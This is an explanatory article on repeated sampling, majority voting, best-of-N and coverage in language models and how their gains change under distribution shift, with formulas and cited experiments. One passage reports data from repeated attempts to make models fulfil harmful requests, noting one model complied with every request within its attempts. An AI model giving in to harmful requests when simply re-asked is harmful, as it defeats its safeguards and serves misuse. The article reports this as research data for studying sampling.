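# Does repeated sampling make language models more reliable out of distribution?

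## What are repeated sampling and distribution shift?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text and answers a question by generating text one small piece at a time. Most models choose each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Repeated sampling means drawing several answers to one question from the same model, then combining them or picking one. It often raises accuracy on mathematics and coding tasks. Distribution shift is a difference between the problems people used to build or tune a system and the problems they later give it, and it usually lowers accuracy. How far repeated sampling makes up for that loss depends on what has shifted and on what counts as making up for it.

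### How one question gets several answers

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, work through a case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the top candidate has a probability of 0.64. At temperature 0.5 it has 0.87, and at temperature 2 only 0.45, with the rest going to the weaker candidates. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software usually treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to take the top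 token every time, a procedure called greedy decoding.

The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new scores for the next step, so one different word early on can change the rest of a calculation. Different texts can still end in the same answer, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in it. Together, the model, prompt and temperature determine a probability distribution over answers to each question, and repeated sampling draws from that distribution. Its two most important features are the probability of a correct answer and the most common answer, meaning the one with the highest probability, which may be wrong. Averaging the probability of a correct answer over a set of problems gives single-sample accuracy.

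A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which researchers sent one large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of additions slightly changes the total. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests arrive at once. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2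 and 0.8. It can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, but it is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, which draws on the whole distribution.

It is not obvious how high to set the temperature. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per question from small models at each of twelve temperatures between 0.1 and 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the hard problems that got at least one correct answer differed. For example, two of the 1,024 answers to one contest problem were correct at temperature 0.7, and none were at 0.9. That difference is weak evidence of a temperature effect, because even if the success rate stayed at 2 in 1,024, about one batch in seven would contain no correct answers.

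### Combining five answers

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, shows what one can do with several samples. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? Nine eggs remain, so the answer is $18. Suppose that five samples end in 18, 14, 18, 26 and 18. (Forgetting the muffins gives 26, and pricing the seven eggs she uses gives 14.)

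Majority vote returns the most common answer, here 18. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method, under the name self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The winning answer does not need more than half the votes, so 18 would still win if only two of the five answers were 18 and the other three all differed. The method relies on the hypothesis that a problem may have several correct solutions that lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. This fails when a model tends to make one particular mistake. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Essays would need a further rule for deciding when two of them agree.

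Best-of-N scores the N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers, and it can be wrong. If it gave its top score to the text ending in 26, best-of-five would return 26 even though three of the five samples were right. On another problem, best-of-N might return a correct answer that only one sample reached, which a vote could not do. Some tasks allow an exact checker instead, such as a proof checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows.

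Coverage, also known as pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. It measures the supply of correct answers and leaves open whether anyone could pick them out, so it sets an upper limit for every method that chooses among the samples. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by drawing a large pool of N answers to each problem and counting the correct ones, c. The chance that k answers from the pool include a correct one is

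1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. In the egg example N is 5 and c is 3, so one sample succeeds with probability 0.6, two with 0.9 and three with certainty, because only two answers in the pool are wrong.

For the same five answers, a vote among three has an expected accuracy of 80%, compared with 60% for a single sample and 100% for coverage. Of the ten ways to draw three answers from the five, seven contain at least two 18s, so the vote is correct. The other three are three-way ties, which a random choice settles correctly a third of the time. Researchers estimate voting accuracy on a larger scale in much the same way. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes drawing 500 random subsets of each size from a pool of 128 answers per problem and counting how often the vote is correct. The gap between coverage and voting accuracy matters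 in practice because, as Brown and colleagues found on mathematics problems, coverage keeps rising after the accuracy of votes and reward models has levelled off.

### Shifted relative to what?

Distribution shift is usually defined as a difference between two datasets in the joint distribution of questions and correct answers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, separates a change in the questions from a change in what counts as the right answer. An example of the second is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Mathematics and coding tests mostly change the questions and keep the same standard of correctness.

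Defining distribution shift requires two sets of data, and for a language model there are at least four candidates for the reference set. The most obvious is the pretraining data, the huge general collection of text from which the model first learns to predict the next token. But developers then post-train the model on worked solutions and graded tasks, which can make an unusual kind of problem ordinary. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) trained models from random starting values on post-training data alone. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, although the makers of the data had removed problems that closely resembled those in the tests. Hassid and colleagues argue that developers respond to each hard new benchmark by building training material like it. If so, a contest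 problem may be unlike anything in the pretraining data but similar to many examples in the post-training data.

Distribution shift can also be measured against the worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several words, so that "Elon Musk" becomes "nk". They called their test out-of-distribution because the prompt showed two-letter examples and the test asked for four letters. That is true relative to the prompt, but longer examples may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. With best-of-N, the reward model's training data is another reference, since a question may resemble the answering model's training data but not the reward model's. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, note that reward models have a limited ability to generalise to new material.

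Researchers can also create distribution shift by keeping the test fixed and changing the training data. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) always tests on GSM8K, but trains copies of two small models on different sets of 30,000 mathematics problems, selected by topic, complexity or the size of the answers. The same GSM8K problem can then be in-distribution for one copy of a model and out-of-distribution for another.

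Shifts also differ in what changes. A shift in wording might introduce typing errors, new names or an irrelevant sentence about the weather into the egg problem. A shift in language might put it into Swahili. A shift in difficulty or length might give the woman six kinds of bird and a month of sales to add up. A shift in the combination of skills might require calculating her income after tax in another currency, when the model has seen each operation but never this sequence. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) calls that a compositional shift. A shift in subject matter might replace the eggs with organic chemistry. Real shifts usually combine several of these changes. For example, translating a problem into a language with little training text changes the language and usually makes the problem harder for the model.

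In ordinary use, prompts shift in several ways at once. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares prompts from different months, user groups and regions. One model was trained on prompts from the same source as the test and another on prompts from a different group, and a third model judged their answers. The model trained on the different group lost more often as the measured shift increased.

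### Who decides that a problem is out-of-distribution?

Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's pretraining data to say whether a test lies outside them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses. Models that anyone can download only partly solve this problem, since none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, as Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. A broad summary cannot settle whether the data include a given problem or a near copy of it.

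Researchers therefore often label test data "out-of-distribution" without checking that it differs from the training data, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls "assumed shift". A more cautious approach is to train a small model on a corpus whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used machine-written children's stories that should contain practically no typing errors, so a misspelt story is new to a model trained only on them. However, such a model only loosely resembles the large commercial ones. Researchers can overestimate or underestimate how well large models handle new data. A model may look robust because the "new" test resembles its pretraining data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, or it may fail a familiar problem because the prompt format has changed.

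### What would count as an improvement?

Suppose that voting over repeated samples raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 88% on familiar problems and from 40% to 48% on shifted ones. The model gets better at shifted problems, but the gap between the two stays at 40 percentage points. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, reserve the word "robust" for consistent performance across familiar and shifted problems. They used one set of questions about Wikipedia articles as the reference and fifteen other question sets as out-of-distribution tests, then checked whether any of more than 350 models did better on those fifteen than its reference score would predict. By that standard, a method that raises accuracy equally on both kinds of problem improves the model without making it more robust.

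Whether a model repeats its answer and whether that answer is correct need separate measurements. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures them separately. If a model always solves the same 80 problems out of 100, voting doesn't change its accuracy. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving each problem on each run, and the runs are independent, a vote over five runs is right 94% of the time. But voting can also make mistakes more consistent. If the model has an 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer on each run, the vote returns that answer 94% of the time.

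The size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. A rise from 80% to 88% on familiar problems and a rise from 40% to 48% on shifted problems are both gains of 8 points. But the first removes 40% of the errors, since 20 wrong answers in every hundred become 12, while the second removes only 13%, since 60 become 52. A third scale uses odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Awadalla and colleagues plot the logarithm of the odds because familiar and shifted scores then fall roughly on a straight line. The odds grow by a factor of 1.8 on the familiar problems and 1.4 on the shifted ones, so the gap widens on that scale.

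Published results show the same effect. Wang and colleagues used Google's PaLM model to compare a vote of 40 samples with a single greedy answer, which is a slightly different baseline from single-sample accuracy. Voting raised accuracy from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, and from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. AQuA gained more percentage points (12.5 against 7.6), but voting removed a larger share of the errors on SVAMP (36% against 19%). The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.7 on both.

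## How does accuracy grow with the number of samples?

On a single problem, coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, as long as the model has any chance of answering correctly. Majority-vote accuracy approaches 100% or zero, depending on whether the model's most common answer is right. A benchmark averages many problems, so its coverage can keep rising after its voting accuracy has levelled off or begun to fall. These patterns follow from mathematics and appear in experiments on fixed sets of problems. Those experiments vary the number of samples but not the shift, so it is an inference that the patterns also hold on shifted problems.

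### One problem

Suppose that a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. All n samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the coverage of that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, each extra sample multiplies the chance that all of them are wrong by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. When p is 1%, coverage, the chance of at least one correct answer, is 63% after 100 samples and 95% after 300. For any small p, reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p samples. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however many samples are drawn.

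A vote depends on the whole distribution of answers. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability as n grows, so if one answer is more probable than every other, it eventually wins. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the egg problem, 18, 30% of the time and no other answer more than 10% of the time. The vote converges to 18, although 70% of the samples are wrong. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 26 with a probability of 35%, the vote converges to 26. Coverage still approaches 100%, because the chance that at least one sample gives 18 grows with n.

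The arithmetic is simplest when there are only two possible answers. The vote is then right if more than half of the samples are, and for odd n this has the probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

At p = 0.6 the vote is right 68% of the time with 5 samples, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. At p = 0.4 the figures are 32%, 15% and 2%. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive what happens when two votes join an odd number of existing ones. The newcomers change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them go to the other side. Starting from 2m − 1 votes, accuracy therefore changes by

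C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half, so extra votes always raise accuracy, and negative when p is below one half, so they always lower it. The change shrinks as votes are added. At p = 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 4.8 percentage points, and going from three to five adds 3.5. It shrinks faster when p is far from one half, because p(1 − p) is then smaller.

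### How many samples are enough?

With more than two possible answers, the number of samples needed depends on the lead D, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of its nearest rival. After n samples the correct answer is ahead by nD votes on average, but chance moves the gap by an amount that grows with √n. The lead becomes reliable once nD is well above √n, which means that n must be well above 1/D². *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that 2 ln(1/δ)/D² samples keep the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer below δ, and that some problems need on the order of 1/D² samples.

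An exact checker needs only one correct sample. Huang and colleagues put the number of samples this takes at about 1/D, where D is the correct answer's lead in probability over the most common wrong answer. The correct answer must have a probability of at least D to lead by D. That is a worst case, and the checker's advantage over voting can be much larger in practice. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 28% of the time, a vote needs roughly 4,000 samples to put the correct answer ahead with 95% confidence, while the checker needs nine. If the wrong answer is more common, D is negative and more samples won't make the vote reliable, but the checker still needs only nine as long as the correct answer's probability stays at 30%.

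The lead alone does not settle how many votes are enough. Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, show that the chance of a wrong vote shrinks roughly as exp(−mn), where

m = (√p₁ − √p₂)²

and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers. Take a lead of five percentage points. If two answers split all the samples 52.5% to 47.5%, the formula asks for about 2,400 samples to reach 95% reliability. If the top two answers have 10% and 5%, and the rest of the samples scatter over rare answers, it asks for about 350. Most samples in the second case go to neither of the two leaders, so there is less noise in the race between them. Feng and colleagues estimated m from 100 samples per question for several small and medium-sized models, and compared it with how fast the voting error on each question actually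 fell. The correlations they plot range from 0.86 to 1.00.

### From one problem to a benchmark

Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the coverage formula overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that single-sample accuracy is 50%. The average of (1 − p)ᵏ is then 1/(k + 1), which leaves about 9% of problems unsolved after ten samples and 1% after 100. If every problem instead had a success rate of exactly 50%, only about 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten. In the first benchmark, the model solves the easy problems within a few samples, and further gains depend on the hard ones.

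Brown and colleagues found that a power law, in which the number of samples is raised to a fixed exponent, often describes the growth of coverage well. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the failure rate on any single problem should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. They confirmed this with Brown and colleagues' data on 128 competition mathematics problems and another team's data on repeated attempts to get models to fulfil 159 harmful requests. The power law comes from averaging across problems with different success rates. If the density of problems with a very low success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the share of problems still unsolved after k samples falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ.

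The smaller the exponent b, the more samples further progress takes. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many samples if b is 1, four times as many if b is 0.5 and sixteen times as many if b is 0.25. The failure rate can fall faster than any power law when a benchmark has no tail of nearly impossible problems. This happened with Llama 3 8B, a model in the second dataset, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the spread of single-sample success rates to forecast the exponent. In simulated data, their forecast had about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the coverage curve.

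*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) expresses coverage with k samples as a weighted average of G(τ), the share of problems whose success rate per sample is at least τ. The weights are k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. Most of the weight is on values of τ up to a few times 1/k, so coverage at 100 samples depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate of around 1% or more. As k grows without limit, coverage approaches the share of problems with a success rate above zero.

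Single-sample accuracy is a poor predictor of how much coverage will grow. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two sets of three problems. The success rates are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. One sample solves 53% of the first set on average and 13% of the second. With 20 samples, coverage is 67% on the first set and 84% on the second. The model is much better at two of the problems in the first set, but it rarely solves the other one, even in 20 tries.

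Voting error can also follow a power law. Feng and colleagues show that for a broad family of benchmarks, the average error on problems whose most common answer is correct falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error falls most slowly on problems where the top two answers are nearly tied. Real benchmarks also contain problems whose most common answer is wrong, and on those, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

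### When more votes lower accuracy

Consider a benchmark of two-answer questions. On 60% of them the model is right 85% of the time, and on the other 40% it is right 40% of the time. The formula for adding votes gives these accuracies:

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| 25 | 100% | 15% | 66% |
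| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Five votes are better than one, but 25 are slightly worse than one. The easy questions are further from an even split, so the vote on them settles quickly and they have little left to gain after nine samples. Accuracy on the hard questions goes on falling long after that. The opposite can also happen. When Chen and colleagues simulated success rates of 65% and 10%, accuracy first fell and then rose, because the hard questions were now the ones that settled quickly. (Their printed theorem reverses one of the conditions for a rise followed by a fall, but their simulations agree with the formula.)

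In a test of a real model, GPT-3.5, overall accuracy also rose at first and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. The model judged 500 factual claims, choosing for each among four verdicts such as "supported" and "not enough evidence". Accuracy rose steadily on the claims where the most common verdict was right and fell steadily on the others. On one of the claims where it fell, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time.

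Voting over many samples can raise average accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on many individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, with losses on 65.7% of the questions. The averages still rose because the gain on a question can be larger than the loss. A model that is right 20% of the time on a question can lose at most 20 points, while one that is right 40% of the time, with its errors scattered across the wrong options, can gain up to 60. The largest gain on a single question was 70 points, and the largest loss was 47.

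Accuracy growth also depends on the format of the answers. Feng and colleagues found a consistent power law for a small model on grade-school word problems with free-form answers, but for a larger model on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond, the curve often changed direction. They suggest that wrong free-form answers scatter over many values, while wrong multiple-choice answers fall on a few options, so one of those options can overtake the correct answer.

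### What large sampling logs show

In 2024 Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried to pick the right answer by voting, with a reward model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. This difference makes sense because the problems that the model first solves between the hundredth and the ten-thousandth sample mostly have success rates below 1%, and an answer that rare almost never wins a vote.

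When an exact check can pick out the correct answers, the extra coverage becomes accuracy. Brown and colleagues also asked a different model to repair 300 reported faults in public software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, as judged by each project's own tests. Sampling did not help where a model lacked the skill. Pythia, a family of older models, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. The larger Llama-3-70B failed on only one of 128 grade-school problems after 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to that problem was wrong.

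*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reanalysed logs like these to find out why voting stops improving. One log contains 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. About 27% of single samples were correct. Coverage rose to 88% with 256 samples, whereas voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly changed. That is about the same as the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. On another 43% of problems, the model produced the correct answer at least once but gave a particular wrong answer more often.

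Much of voting's accuracy came from problems where the model's errors were scattered across different wrong answers, so the correct answer could win without a majority. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting also succeeded on another 25% of the problems. A forecast that counts only problems with success rates above one half would therefore have missed more than half of the final voting accuracy.

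How soon accuracy plateaus depends on how concentrated the answers are. Bay and Yearick measure this with an effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each different answer. It equals n when there are n equally common answers, and its median on MATH-500 was about 13. They recommend stopping after a small multiple of this number of samples, which works for the MATH-500 log but not in general. Two answers with probabilities of 51% and 49% have an effective number of about 2, yet a vote needs thousands of samples to reliably pick the more common one. The top answer's lead is a better guide, but estimating it requires sampling.

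### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick also calculate an effective number of samples, which sounds similar but answers a different question: how precisely do n samples per problem measure a model's average accuracy? Two answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, because some problems are easy and others hard. If ρ is the correlation between them, n samples of each problem are worth

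n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

samples taken from separate problems. Survey researchers use the same correction when they interview several members of one household. However large n becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

In the MATH-500 log, ρ is about 0.4, so 256 samples of one problem measure the model's general accuracy about as precisely as one sample each from 2.5 problems. The full 128,000 samples, spread over 500 problems, are about as informative as one sample each from 1,240 problems. In Brown and colleagues' data, 10,000 samples of one problem are equivalent to one sample each from about two problems. This limit applies when the benchmark represents a wider class of problems, as it usually does. If the goal is to measure accuracy on those 500 problems alone, more samples keep making the estimate more precise.

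The correlation of 0.4 comes from differences between problems, so it doesn't limit the vote on a single problem. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases. Two tosses of that coin are correlated, because a first toss of heads suggests that the coin favours heads. But for a coin with a given bias, each toss is independent of the last. Bay and Yearick checked for correlation within a problem by comparing five separate sampling sessions with the same model, and found almost none (0.0007). A vote of 256 samples therefore counts 256 independent votes. It stops improving because it has already settled on the model's most common answer, which is sometimes wrong.

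### How much of coverage is guessing?

A model can also guess a correct answer by luck, and over thousands of tries at least one lucky guess becomes much more likely. Answers to competition problems are often small whole numbers, which are easier to guess. On a question with four options, trying each option once gives 100% coverage in four attempts.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used. Its baseline ignores the question and lists the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set, in order of frequency. With 1,000 guesses, the baseline covers 73% of the problems, while 1,000 samples from Llama-3-70B cover 97%. But ten samples from the model followed by 990 of the baseline's guesses cover 91%, so most of the model's advantage over guessing comes from its first ten samples.

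Among weaker models, every Pythia model that Yona and colleagues tested scored below the guessing baseline. The rise that Brown and colleagues had reported for the tiny Pythia-160M, from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, therefore may not reflect a large hidden ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model they tested had reached the correct answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine of them. In one, the model made up a travel time for a cyclist, set up a meaningless equation and got the arithmetic wrong, but still arrived at the correct distance of 5 miles.

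Stronger models reach fewer of their correct answers by luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B to grade-school problems and found that over 90% followed valid steps, even on problems that the model rarely solved. Proofs and computer programs are also much harder to guess than numbers. But for short answers, a rise in coverage on unfamiliar problems is weak evidence of ability unless coverage is higher than guessing from a list of common answers would give.

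### Why do stronger models gain less?

The gains from voting were large when the method was new. Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 43.0% to 69.2% by taking 40 samples, with no worked examples in the prompt. Three years later, Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 percentage points on questions that require combining facts from several documents, at about 20 times the cost of a single answer.

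Loo found that the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples, and concludes that repeated sampling has become wasteful for strong models and can even harm them. The evidence for harm is thin because the test of the smaller model used only 250 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 0.4 points. Another language model also read the samples and chose the final answer, so the result is an imperfect guide to plain voting, where extra votes make a wrong result less likely on problems the model usually solves.

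The gains are also small partly because accuracy was already high. Going from 98% to 99.6% removes four fifths of the errors, whereas PaLM's rise of 26 points removed fewer than half. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares four models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering with four that do not. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which already scored about 95%, and 3.5 points for the others. Voting removed 25% of the errors in both groups.

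That equality did not hold on four other benchmarks, two of contest mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions, where voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models'. The reasoning models also gained more percentage points, even though they started from higher accuracy.

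## Why can two shifts of equal severity leave different gains?

Two shifts that lower single-sample accuracy equally can leave very different gains from voting, because the gain depends on which wrong answers the model gives as well as how often it is wrong. A shift can scatter the errors over many answers, make one wrong answer the most common, or leave the model unable to produce the correct answer. Voting helps only when the errors are scattered. This follows from arithmetic, and experiments on image classifiers have tested part of it directly, but for language models under shift it is mostly an inference.

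### Three effects on the answers

The egg problem illustrates each effect. Suppose the woman keeps six kinds of bird and the question asks for a month's income. A model that knows the method may still make a mistake in the long calculation, but different mistakes give different totals, so the correct total can win the vote even if most samples are wrong. Suppose instead that the question adds that four of the eggs are smaller than usual. A model that tends to subtract those four will often answer $10, which may become more common than the correct answer, $18. If the question is in a language the model can't read, the model may answer $18 only by luck.

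In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Yu, Tan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On one problem, the model answered 2 more often than 4, the correct answer. Accuracy on that problem fell as the number of votes rose from 1 to 30, while accuracy on the other two rose and then levelled off. Each test had only five trials, so the percentages are rough.

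Popular wrong answers also tend to win again in a new set of samples. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examines votes on workflows, which are plans for using a series of software tools. In 24 of 25 cases where a wrong workflow won the vote among samples from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the same workflow won in another run. In 18 such cases with GPT-4o-mini, the best correct workflow came within two votes of the winner only once. If the wrong workflows had won because of unlucky sampling, the votes would be closer and the winners would change between runs.

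A majority vote can fail because a wrong answer is more popular than the correct one or because the model can't produce the correct one. Checking whether the correct answer is among the losing votes helps distinguish these cases. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports this check for three models, with 16 samples on each of 150 questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, the model may still be able to produce the correct answer, because an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 samples 85% of the time.

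Althoubi measures how scattered the errors are with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give answer a, the index is

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers

For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, the index of error concentration averaged 0.38 on the competition problems of MATH-500, 0.14 on the harder AIME contest and 0.65 on the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond. Compared with MATH-500, this model's errors are more scattered on one unfamiliar test, AIME, and more concentrated on another, GPQA Diamond. The multiple-choice format explains part of the difference, because a question with three wrong options has an index of at least a third over many samples.

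When few samples are correct, scattered errors usually don't let the correct answer win the vote. Althoubi looked at problems where at most three of eight samples were correct, including problems with no correct samples. The vote returned the correct answer on 10% of these problems for models that reason at length before answering, and on 14% for other models.

### Three shifts from 80% to 50%

Suppose that on familiar problems a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.8 and each of five wrong answers with probability 0.04. Its single-sample accuracy is 80%, and a vote of five samples is right 98% of the time. Now consider three different shifts, each of which lowers single-sample accuracy to 50%:

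- **Case A, scattered errors.** On every problem, the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and each of the five wrong answers has 0.1.
- **Case B, a popular wrong answer.** On half the problems the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, and on the other half it has 0.1. A single wrong answer takes the rest.
- **Case C, out of reach.** The model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half.

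| | A: scattered errors | B: popular wrong answer | C: out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Vote of 5 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Vote of 25 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| Vote, no limit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage with 5 | 97% | 70% | 50% |
| Coverage, no limit | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The figure of 73% comes from listing the ways in which five votes can fall. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁ to p_K, the chance that n samples give them exactly c₁ to c_K votes is

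n! / (c₁! × … × c_K!) × p₁^c₁ × … × p_K^c_K

*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) sums this expression over every outcome in which the correct answer has the most votes, and treats ties separately. In case A, at least three of the five samples are correct half the time, so the correct answer wins outright. Exactly two are correct 31% of the time. In 48% of those cases, the three wrong samples all differ and the correct answer wins. In another 48%, two of the wrong samples agree, and a random choice settles the tie. In the remaining 4%, all three agree and the correct answer loses. The cases with exactly two correct samples therefore add 22.5 percentage points to the accuracy of the vote. Five-way ties, with one vote for each answer, add another 0.6.

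In case B, five votes raise accuracy from 90% to 99% on the easier half of the problems and lower it from 10% to 1% on the harder half. The gain and the loss cancel because 90% and 10% are equally far from 50%. In case C, voting doesn't change accuracy on any problem, because the votes on each one are either all right or all wrong.

The gain from five votes is 18 points on the familiar problems, 23 points in case A, and zero in cases B and C, so a shift can increase the gain or eliminate it. Voting narrows the gap between familiar and shifted problems from 30 points to 25 in case A, but widens it to 48 in cases B and C. Measured by the share of errors removed, however, the shift in case A makes voting less effective, because five votes remove 90% of the errors on familiar problems and only 46% in case A. With unlimited votes, the share is 100% for both the familiar problems and case A.

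Because a vote converges to the most common answer, the gain from unlimited voting is

(share of problems whose most common answer is correct) − (single-sample accuracy)

A shift enlarges this gain if it lowers single-sample accuracy by more than it lowers the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. In case A, that share stays at 100% while single-sample accuracy falls by 30 points, so the gain grows from 20 to 50 points. In cases B and C, the share falls by 50 points, so the gain falls to zero.

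With enough votes, accuracy can also fall below that of a single sample, as in the earlier benchmark of two-answer questions. If single-sample accuracy is 50%, voting accuracy can settle anywhere from just above zero to 100% as the number of votes grows.

In two of the sampling logs described earlier, single-sample accuracy was about 27%, but voting added 18 points for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500 and only 4 for Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond. Single-sample accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the gain. This comparison is not an experiment on shift, because the models and tests both differ.

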